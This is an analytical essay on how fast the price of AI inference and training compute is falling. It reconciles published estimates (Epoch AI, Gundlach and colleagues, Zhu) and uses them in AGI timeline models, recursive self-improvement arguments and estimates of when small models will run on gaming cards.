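
The result is the gain from using fewer tokens or less chip time per token. It includes the effects of smaller models and distillation, and also of software that keeps chips busier, so it can be larger than the fall in FLOP.

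### The published series

Most published series stop at the third step, and they don't all track the same price. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier, Snodin and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI, tracks the price per token. The researchers set performance levels on six benchmarks and measured how fast the price of reaching each one fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For data since January 2024, the median was 200-fold.

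Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the test, then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of reaching a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks of science questions, mathematics problems and software bug fixes.

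In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, David Roodman and Lynette Bye put the fall in the cost of running a given capability at 13-fold a year. In *The plunging price of thought*, the Epoch AI report behind this kind of estimate, Luke Emberson and Roodman look for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, comparing different models and different settings of the same model, such as how long it reasons before answering.

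Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures something closer to an official price index. His main method, a hedonic index, is the one economists use for computers, whose quality changes too fast for simple price comparisons. He combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale and fitted

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

β measures how much more sellers charge for a more capable model, and the month effects show how the price changes at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year (95% interval 1.1 to 2.4).

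| Series | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | April 2023 to March 2025 | A token from the cheapest model at a fixed score | 9× to 900×, median 50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A whole benchmark at a fixed score | 5× to 10× |
| Emberson and Roodman | Since 2023 | The cheapest way to complete tasks at a fixed level | 13× |
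| Zhu, hedonic index | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token at constant capability, averaged over the market | 1.7× |
| Zhu, same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | A token from the same model | 1.07× |

The figure in the last row is so low because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. In Zhu's data, the average list price rose slightly, so the whole fall in his hedonic index came from the models on sale becoming more capable.

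### Why the rates differ

The price of a token can fall much faster than the price of an answer. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to answer a question, so an answer costs one cent. A year later, a reasoning model with the same benchmark score costs 50 cents per million tokens but uses 8,000 tokens, so an answer costs 0.4 cents. The token price has fallen 20-fold, but the price of an answer has fallen only 2.5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their rates are lower than Epoch AI's token-price series. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start a year later, after some of the earliest price cuts.

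The chosen level matters at least as much. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the science results into bands, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a high score is often large and expensive, so later models can undercut it by a lot, while small, cheap models can already get low scores.

High capability levels also have short histories, so a single drop can produce a huge yearly rate, as happened with one of Scher's catch-up lines. A 5.5-fold fall in three months equals a fall of over 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's fastest trends all came from the last year of its data, and it was less confident that they would continue.

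Zhu's estimate depends heavily on the dates used. Half of the total fall in his index came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered his data, and September 2025, when small versions of GPT-5 did. Starting the series one month later, after the February drop, lowers the rate of decline from 1.7-fold to 1.5-fold a year. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall at all. An earlier version of the paper gave a yearly fall of about 2.1-fold because it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source. Most of the 203 models priced in both July and August hadn't changed price.

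His index also averages over everything on sale, including models that few people would buy. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, he found a 7-fold yearly fall, or 21-fold when he gave more weight to models that processed more tokens. These estimates use data from a single marketplace and a slightly different method, so it is unclear how much weighting by usage would change the main index.

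Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model that can do a job, which is usually what matters to a forecaster. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest token price fell 1.6-fold a year. Among models that would have ranked in the top quarter that month, it fell 2.3-fold. Both rates are far below Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold. Their series starts two years earlier, and it can also count the savings when a new model reaches an old level with less reasoning, which token prices don't reflect. These differences may not explain the whole gap.

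Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task as well, but the answer changes sign with the window:

- a pooled index starting in April 2025 rises 1.4-fold a year
- an index using 7-month windows, starting in September 2025, rises 2.2-fold
- an index using 13-month windows, starting in March 2026, falls 1.6-fold

All three intervals are consistent with no change. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. His latest version withdraws an earlier claim about the per-task price. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

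Even the per-token rate depends on the choice of benchmarks. Zhu found signs that six of the ten tests linking older and newer models in his scale may have leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but under one way of handling measurement error it lowered the estimated yearly fall in price per token from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. This can happen because a price index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale, and those distances can change even when the ranking doesn't.

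### Removing hardware and markups

Better chips lower the price of running the same model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A price series that ends in mid-2024 therefore needs almost no correction for better hardware, while one that covers the move to Blackwell may need a larger correction than the average rate suggests. Providers also keep using chips they bought years ago, so their costs take time to reflect the newest hardware.

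Markups are harder to observe. Epoch AI attributes the fall in token prices to both competition and greater efficiency, but price lists don't separate the two. Gundlach and colleagues therefore look at open-weight models, because competition between providers should keep their prices close to the cost of running them.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware correction |
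|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× |
| Contest mathematics (AIME) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | – |

The figures are yearly falls in price with 90% intervals. For software, the interval includes a rise in price. Their estimate that algorithms improve running efficiency about 3-fold a year comes from the last column.

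Gundlach and colleagues make a small mistake in their hardware correction, though it hardly affects the result. They divide by 1.43 because they assume that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year. In the Epoch AI estimate they cite, performance per dollar rises 30% a year, so the correct divisor is 1.3, which gives about 3.6-fold. Using the newer figure of 49% gives 3.1-fold for both tests.

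The treatment of markups is more doubtful. Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open-weight models suggests that falling markups made science answers 1.15 times cheaper each year and mathematics answers 2.5 times cheaper. But a developer charges the same price per token for both subjects, so a change in its markup should affect them about equally. Some of the difference could arise because different models are cheapest on each test, and much of it could be chance because the intervals are wide. Developers of closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics, in which case the correction removes real progress.

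The mathematics figure would also require very high initial markups. A 2.5-fold yearly fall compounds to about 4.2-fold over the 19 months of data, so unless providers ended up selling at a loss, they must have started by charging at least four times their costs.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Among all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably prefer to exclude the beaten models, since a buyer who cares only about price and score would not choose them. But excluding them also favors models that happen to do well on the particular test.

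### An example with a wrong markup

Suppose a provider charged $100 for a batch of tasks in January 2025 and $12.50 for the same batch, done equally well, in January 2026. The price fell 8-fold. The provider now spends $10 on the batch, so its markup is 1.25, but nobody outside the company knows what the markup was a year earlier. Chip performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.49.

| Markup in January 2025 | Cost then | Fall in cost | Algorithmic gain per year | Years until a 1,000-fold gain |
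|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $40 | 4× | 2.7× | 7.0 |
| 1.25, unchanged | $80 | 8× | 5.4× | 4.1 |
| 0.8, selling at a loss | $125 | 12.5× | 8.4× | 3.2 |

An analyst who assumes a constant markup when it halved will estimate the algorithmic gain at 5.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. If the analyst projects that rate for five years, the error doubles every year and reaches 32-fold. Markups can't keep falling for long, because a provider can't stay in business if its prices keep falling relative to its costs.

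Prices can also understate efficiency gains if providers' markups rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Shortages let providers charge more. Rising markups may be one reason Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026, though his data isn't enough to test this.

### Chips that improve faster than their FLOP/s

The usual hardware correction counts only arithmetic, so it attributes some of the improvement in chips to algorithms. The world's capacity to run agents, which depends heavily on memory, grew 1.8 times as much as its arithmetic capacity in the year that Epoch AI measured.

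To see roughly how large this error is, suppose the same ratio applies to each dollar spent on chips. The yearly hardware gain becomes 1.49 × 1.8, or about 2.6-fold. Dividing the 4.7-fold fall in the price of open-weight mathematics by this gain leaves 1.8-fold for algorithms, compared with 3.1-fold under the usual correction.

The true effect on that estimate is probably smaller, because Epoch AI's index assumes agents with very long histories, while the mathematics test has short questions. The period is also later than the one Gundlach and colleagues studied. But 3-fold a year may be too high for agents doing long tasks.

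Energy use gives a rough check on the rate estimated by Gundlach and colleagues. They compare it with a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) found after accounting for hardware. But if that gain took two years, it was about 1.8-fold a year, which supports a lower rate than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

### Why the best performance costs more

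Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the price of running whichever model held the record on each of their three tests. That price rose 3- to 18-fold a year, though the estimates are rough because each test had only five to seven record holders. An increase makes sense because developers set new records partly by using larger models and longer reasoning, and the extra computation can outweigh a year of price cuts.

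In the following example, the cost of reaching any fixed score falls by a factor of 10 each year, but with the same methods, each new record score takes 100 times as much computation as the previous record.

| | Price of 60% | Price of 80% | Price of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $10 (record) | – | – |
| Year 2 | $1 | $100 (record) | – |
| Year 3 | $0.10 | $10 | $1,000 (record) |

In each column, the price of a fixed score, such as 60%, falls 10-fold a year, while the price of the record score rises 10-fold. Someone who always wants the best model therefore pays more every year. At the extreme, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles.

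Some of the progress in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more per answer. On the science test, the trend among the most cost-effective models would raise a score from 50% to 79% in a year, but only to 66% if the price of running the test stayed the same. The effect was smaller for mathematics and software. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more in those subjects without directly raising the cost of running the models.

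The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making them reason for longer, which leaves users with a lasting cost. Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, that the burden doesn't last because the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

Costs can also rise in dollars without rising relative to human labor, because the newest models do longer tasks. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, compared the cost of using models with the cost of paying people for the same work. On tasks long enough that a model succeeds only half the time, the model cost well under what a person would, and the ratio of model cost to human cost showed no upward trend. Even under strict limits on this ratio, the length of task that models could do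 doubled about every three months. However, models may succeed mostly on the tasks that are cheap for them. If so, a typical task of the same length would cost more.

How long an AI system stays expensive to run depends on how fast running costs fall. Suppose the first system able to do skilled human work costs 500 times as much to run as the human labor it could replace. Its running cost must fall 100-fold to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labor. That would take two years if costs fall 10-fold a year, about three years at 5-fold, and about nine at the 1.7-fold rate of Zhu's index.

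Denain gives some reasons why the faster rates might not hold for such a system. Below some number of parameters, a model probably can't work well as a general agent, however good the model it learned from. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do better on benchmarks than on other work. So a small model that matches a large one's test scores may not be able to replace it in an actual job.

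## Turning the estimates into a date

To put a date on AGI, a forecaster needs two things: the compute it would take to train one with the methods of some reference year, and a projection of how much effective compute the largest training run will have in each later year. AGI becomes possible when the second amount reaches the first. Nobody knows the requirement to within a few powers of ten, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. The chance of AGI by a given year is the share of that probability on requirements the largest run has already reached:

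P(AGI by year t) = P(requirement ≤ C × (s × g)ᵗ)

Here C is the effective compute of the largest run at the start, t is the number of years since then, s is the yearly growth in the largest run's physical compute, and g is the yearly efficiency gain. If the largest run in 2030 has 10³³ FLOP of effective compute, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI requires less than that, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 30%.

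### Cotra's calculation with the measured rates

Cotra's 2020 report estimates a date by comparing the range of compute requirements from her weighted anchors with the effective compute implied by her projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Her median was about 2050.

A simplified version shows how much the growth rates matter. It replaces the anchors with a single bell curve over powers of ten, centered on 10³⁵ FLOP with a standard deviation of four powers of ten, and starts from GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blogger's retrospective on the forecast, puts Cotra's expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year, including about 1.3-fold from better methods. Epoch AI's later measurements give 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a 3-fold efficiency gain.

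| Yearly growth in effective compute | AGI by 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6×, as Cotra expected | 7% | 22% | 46% | late 2040 |
| 8.3×, with only the efficiency rate corrected | 28% | 72% | 96% | mid-2032 |
| 10.7×, as measured | 38% | 84% | 99% | early 2031 |

The first median is about ten years earlier than Cotra's, mainly because she expected growth to slow and this version keeps it constant. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the dates. Correcting the efficiency rate makes the median about eight years earlier, and correcting physical compute as well makes it earlier by a little over one more year.

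Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers but assumed slower progress than they found. This was partly because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark but can't yet tune them to a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten replies that AlexNet's score was an easy target, which made progress look slow. Cotra warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecast.

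She also used single growth rates instead of ranges. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought this made the forecast overconfident. In 2020, someone who gave the first and last rows of the table equal weight would have put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 22%, three times the figure in the first row.

### Davidson's feedback loops

In Cotra's model, growth doesn't depend on what AI can already do. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, changed this in 2023. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that his model combines her framework with economists' models of automation. It keeps her way of estimating the training requirement and adds two feedback loops. In the first, impressive AI systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs. Investors notice at a definite moment, called wake-up, and spending then starts to grow faster. In the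 second, AI systems take over part of the research on software and chips.

For the second loop, Davidson split the work into many tasks. His central estimate was that an AI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of them as to do 20% of them. Without feedback, growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover that gap in about four years. Feedback shortens the time, mostly near the end. If AI does a fifth of the tasks at negligible cost, researchers can concentrate on the rest and work 1.25 times as fast. They work twice as fast if it does half the tasks and ten times as fast if it does nine-tenths, as long as nothing else runs short.

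According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's changes moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's faster growth rates and got 2030. He also cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 methods, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 result to the growth rates, but those alone moved his date only from about 2040 to late 2034, so the result reflects more than one correction to Cotra's forecast.

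### Forecasts from task length and coding speed

Newer models rely less on estimates of the FLOP that AGI needs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The model still calculates the effective compute this would take, but originally did so by relating effective compute to METR's measurements of task length, then extending the trend to the length the group thought an automated coder would manage. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

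Cotra, who now works at METR, also uses task length to forecast. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could do this for tasks of about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since METR had few tasks that long and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

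Task length has other problems as a basis for dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They now give the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's estimates in August 2026 were:

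- The current uplift is 2, so the uplift minus one is 1.
- That quantity doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the quantity has to reach 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings of five months each, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, the group's adjusted figure from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. If doublings take five months but the current uplift is only 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the date is spring 2030. A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs to all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have favored values that confirmed their existing views.

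The group's forecasts moved much further in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the group's 2025 scenario, AI 2027. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. In August, the group's earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

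A superhuman AI researcher is roughly a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. This milestone covers only AI research, so it can arrive before AGI.

The evidence behind the change is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence. METR measured the speedup by scores on well-specified tests, and progress on everyday research may be slower. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems complete inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with shortening the forecasts but still puts the chance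 of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### How sensitive is the date?

Suppose training AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP with 2025 methods, which is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor after five years of efficiency gains. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute must grow 2,000-fold. The table shows how long that takes at three combinations of growth in physical compute and efficiency, and how the wait changes if the requirement is 100 times lower or higher.

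| Physical × efficiency growth per year | Years to 10²⁸ | Years to 10³⁰ | Years to 10³² | Physical compute of the run that reaches 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 1.6 = 4 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 4 × 3 = 12 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 5 × 10 = 50 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 10²⁸ FLOP |

Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP would be met in early 2031 at the top row's growth rates, August 2028 at the middle row's, or June 2027 at the bottom row's. At the middle row's rates, a requirement 100 times larger would be met less than two years later. Using the top row's rates instead of the middle row's delays the date by 2.4 years, even though the rates in both rows are within the range that researchers have published.

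A general speedup has a large effect because it raises the yearly growth factor to a power. If progress runs at twice its old pace, the middle row's 12-fold yearly growth becomes 144-fold, and the wait for 10³⁰ FLOP falls from 3.1 years to 1.5. At METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, the wait would be between 2.4 years and 1 year.

### Counting the same gain twice

Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the efficiency rate excludes gains that come from growing compute. A lab that quadruples its compute without changing its methods has four times as much effective compute. But its transformer's measured efficiency advantage over an LSTM also grows 1.6-fold, because in the MIT experiments that advantage grew as the cube root of compute. Multiplying the two gives 6.4-fold growth, which counts part of the benefit of the extra compute twice.

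The size of the error depends on how much of the measured rate came from scale. Suppose, at the extreme, that the whole 3-fold annual rate is relative to LSTMs, from a period when training compute grew 4.6-fold a year. Scale then accounts for the cube root of 4.6, or about 1.7-fold a year, which leaves only 1.8-fold from new methods. At 4-fold annual growth in physical compute, the 2,000-fold increase takes 3.9 years instead of 3.1. The same correction moves the last median in the table for Cotra's model from early 2031 to early 2034.

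Future methods may also work better at larger scale than today's. Those gains do belong in the forecast, but they will be smaller if compute grows more slowly. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With A at 10 and T at 100, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 gives 10,000, but raising it further doesn't increase capability until T grows too. The appendix also offers a more hopeful reading of the MIT results. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have them, in which case they might find different methods if compute stopped growing.

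### How fast can compute grow?

Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, according to an Epoch AI estimate that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites. Chip supply has grown more slowly. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had the world's AI computing capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, and in October 2026 Epoch AI found that new capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year.

The largest training run can grow faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, that share has to rise 1.8-fold a year. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A developer that starts from that split, and whose total compute grows with the world's supply, could therefore sustain 4.5-fold growth for about four years, but by then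 it would have no compute left for experiments. For forecasts that reach into the 2030s, 2.5 is a safer value for s than 4 or 5.

Money is a looser limit in the short run. At $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, the three runs in the sensitivity table that reach 10³⁰ effective FLOP would cost $24 billion to $160 billion. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, they would cost about $11 billion to $21 billion by the time they take place. But if a final run still uses a tenth of the developer's research compute, the whole research program would cost over $100 billion.

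Spending can't grow at this rate for long. For physical compute to grow 3.6-fold a year while performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, spending has to grow 2.4-fold. At that rate, a $20 billion budget would exceed the US economy, about $30 trillion, in a little over eight years. Anyone who thinks AGI needs much more than 10³⁰ FLOP should therefore expect, as Cotra did, that growth will slow before AGI arrives.

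Power could be a limit sooner. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, so a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, runs about 700,000 of them. In 90 days they do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With these chips, the fastest path in the sensitivity table would need about 5 gigawatts for its final run, and the slowest about 35. More efficient chips or a longer run would reduce the power needed. In 2024, Epoch AI thought runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest limits. Local opposition may slow construction further. It led developers to cancel at least 20 data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

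### The return to research effort

The calculations with constant growth rates leave out Davidson's second feedback loop. Its strength depends on the return to research effort, r, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If a doubling of research effort goes with one doubling of efficiency, r is 1. Growth economists usually write

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

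where A is efficiency and R is research effort. λ measures how much additional effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find. At a steady rate of progress, r equals λ/β.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and assume that doubling efficiency also doubles the research those chips can do. R then grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A changes in proportion to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows down even with every researcher automated. For example, take λ to be 1 and let the first doubling of efficiency take six months:

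| r | Change in time per doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer each time | 12 years |
| 1 | none | 5 years |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter each time | 2.9 years |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for acceleration in a 2025 report for Forethought. Historically, software progress has depended on a growing number of researchers, because each improvement makes the next harder to find. They argue that once AI can do the research, better software would provide the additional researchers. This could be enough to overcome diminishing returns and cause very rapid progress without any new chips.

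*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether the loop is already strong enough while people still do much of the work. Progress keeps accelerating without further growth in staff or compute if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- The return to research effort. The researchers set it at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3-fold a year.
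- The effect of efficiency on capability. A tenfold efficiency gain adds about 15 points to Epoch AI's index, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm.
- The proportional increase in research effort from one more index point.

The last quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had little proven effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated their gain. Faster engineering also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs compute too. The researchers conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

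The conclusion depends on uncertain inputs. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still grows 3-fold, then r is 2.1 and the threshold is 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may be growing much faster than 3-fold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

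The benefit per point may also have risen recently. In surveys that the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic staff's estimates of their coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If the index rose at its usual 15 points a year, the uplift grew by about 13% per point, close to the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because the newer model was above the usual trend and the two surveys chose their respondents differently.

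### Bottlenecks

An AI that designs a thousand experiments still needs chips to run them. If ideas and experiments can largely replace each other, adding AI researchers speeds up progress even with a fixed number of chips, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, the number of chips limits progress. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth by looking at how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of staff and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's investigators saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

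Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, which the exponent λ represents. A thousandfold increase in researchers makes discovery 1,000 times as fast if λ is 1, but only 32 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and 8 times if it is 0.3. The return r can still be above 1 then if β is low enough, but discovery accelerates less. Companies also have to train a new model before they benefit from most improvements. In August, the AI Futures Project began to simulate these training runs explicitly, which made its projected takeoff somewhat slower.

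Automation may also speed up only some parts of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each takes half the compute, then even if AI cut the compute needed for one of them to zero, total efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down. Gains from keeping chips busier have a similar limit.

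Higher revenue could relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data. That feedback is slower than improving software, because companies have to build the chips and data centers first.

AI may also improve mainly at tasks where a computer can check the result, such as optimizing code. That could be enough to keep algorithmic progress accelerating, which only requires the skills used in AI research. AI might improve much more slowly at work that is harder to check, for lack of suitable training data. The AI Futures Project could then be right about a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if AGI took several more years.

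## Estimating when AGI could run on one computer

The first AGI will probably need a data center, or at least a rack of expensive chips, but smaller models with similar abilities tend to follow large ones. A gaming card that costs $2,000 to $2,500 can already run models that match the test scores of the world's best models from six months to a year earlier. If the first AGI has 2 trillion parameters, a version that fits on such a card would follow an estimated one and a half to eleven years later. This estimate depends mostly on how fast the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls. It would be quite different if AGI were a different kind of program from today's models.

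### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one high-end gaming card with the best models of any size. It counted a model only if all its parameters fit in the card's own memory at about 4 bits each. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB, or 29.8 GiB in the binary units that software uses. Epoch AI set aside 6.6 GiB for the KV cache for about 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for software. The remaining 21 GiB holds roughly 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each. Epoch AI set the limit at 28 billion for the older RTX 4090, which has 24 GB.

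| Test | Average lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote between two anonymous answers) | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, because LM Arena's users write their own questions and the lag there was the longest. But the small models' LM Arena ratings were rising by about 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models, so that gap was closing.

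Epoch AI's data include one case of a small model matching a much larger one. They list GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed its size. Google's Gemma 2, released a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, has 27 billion parameters, about 67 times fewer. It scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, against 31% for GPT-4, and LM Arena's voters rated it slightly higher. But random guessing gives 25% on GPQA Diamond, so GPT-4's score was a low target. A small model might take much longer to match one that can do a professional's job.

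### Small models in 2026

Scores from 2026 suggest the lag is still about a year or less. HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes a comparison that Artificial Analysis published in April. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B scored 42 on the index, level with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, eight months after GPT-5 came out.

The lag is slightly longer on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the frontier model of March 2025, scores 144.6, so the small model was about 11 months behind. The interval around the small model's score is wide enough that the lag could be anywhere from about six months to well over a year.

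In August 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B. Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) that it scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and below that month's version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Qwen has 63 times fewer parameters than the DeepSeek model but nearly matched its score. This is probably partly because the DeepSeek model makes poor use of its size and partly because the index doesn't measure what the extra parameters are good for.

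The small model takes a long time to reach its score. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports almost 29 minutes per task and 128 million output tokens for the whole index. Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026) describes the same problem in its title. A developer who writes the blog Pedal Assist Coding found that on a Mac Studio the model took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet to do some of his work, though the results were good. Artificial Analysis also now lists the model's score as 20 instead of 52, presumably on a newer version of the index. If that is the September version, on which the best models scored 53 at launch, the small model is much further from the frontier than the August comparison suggests.

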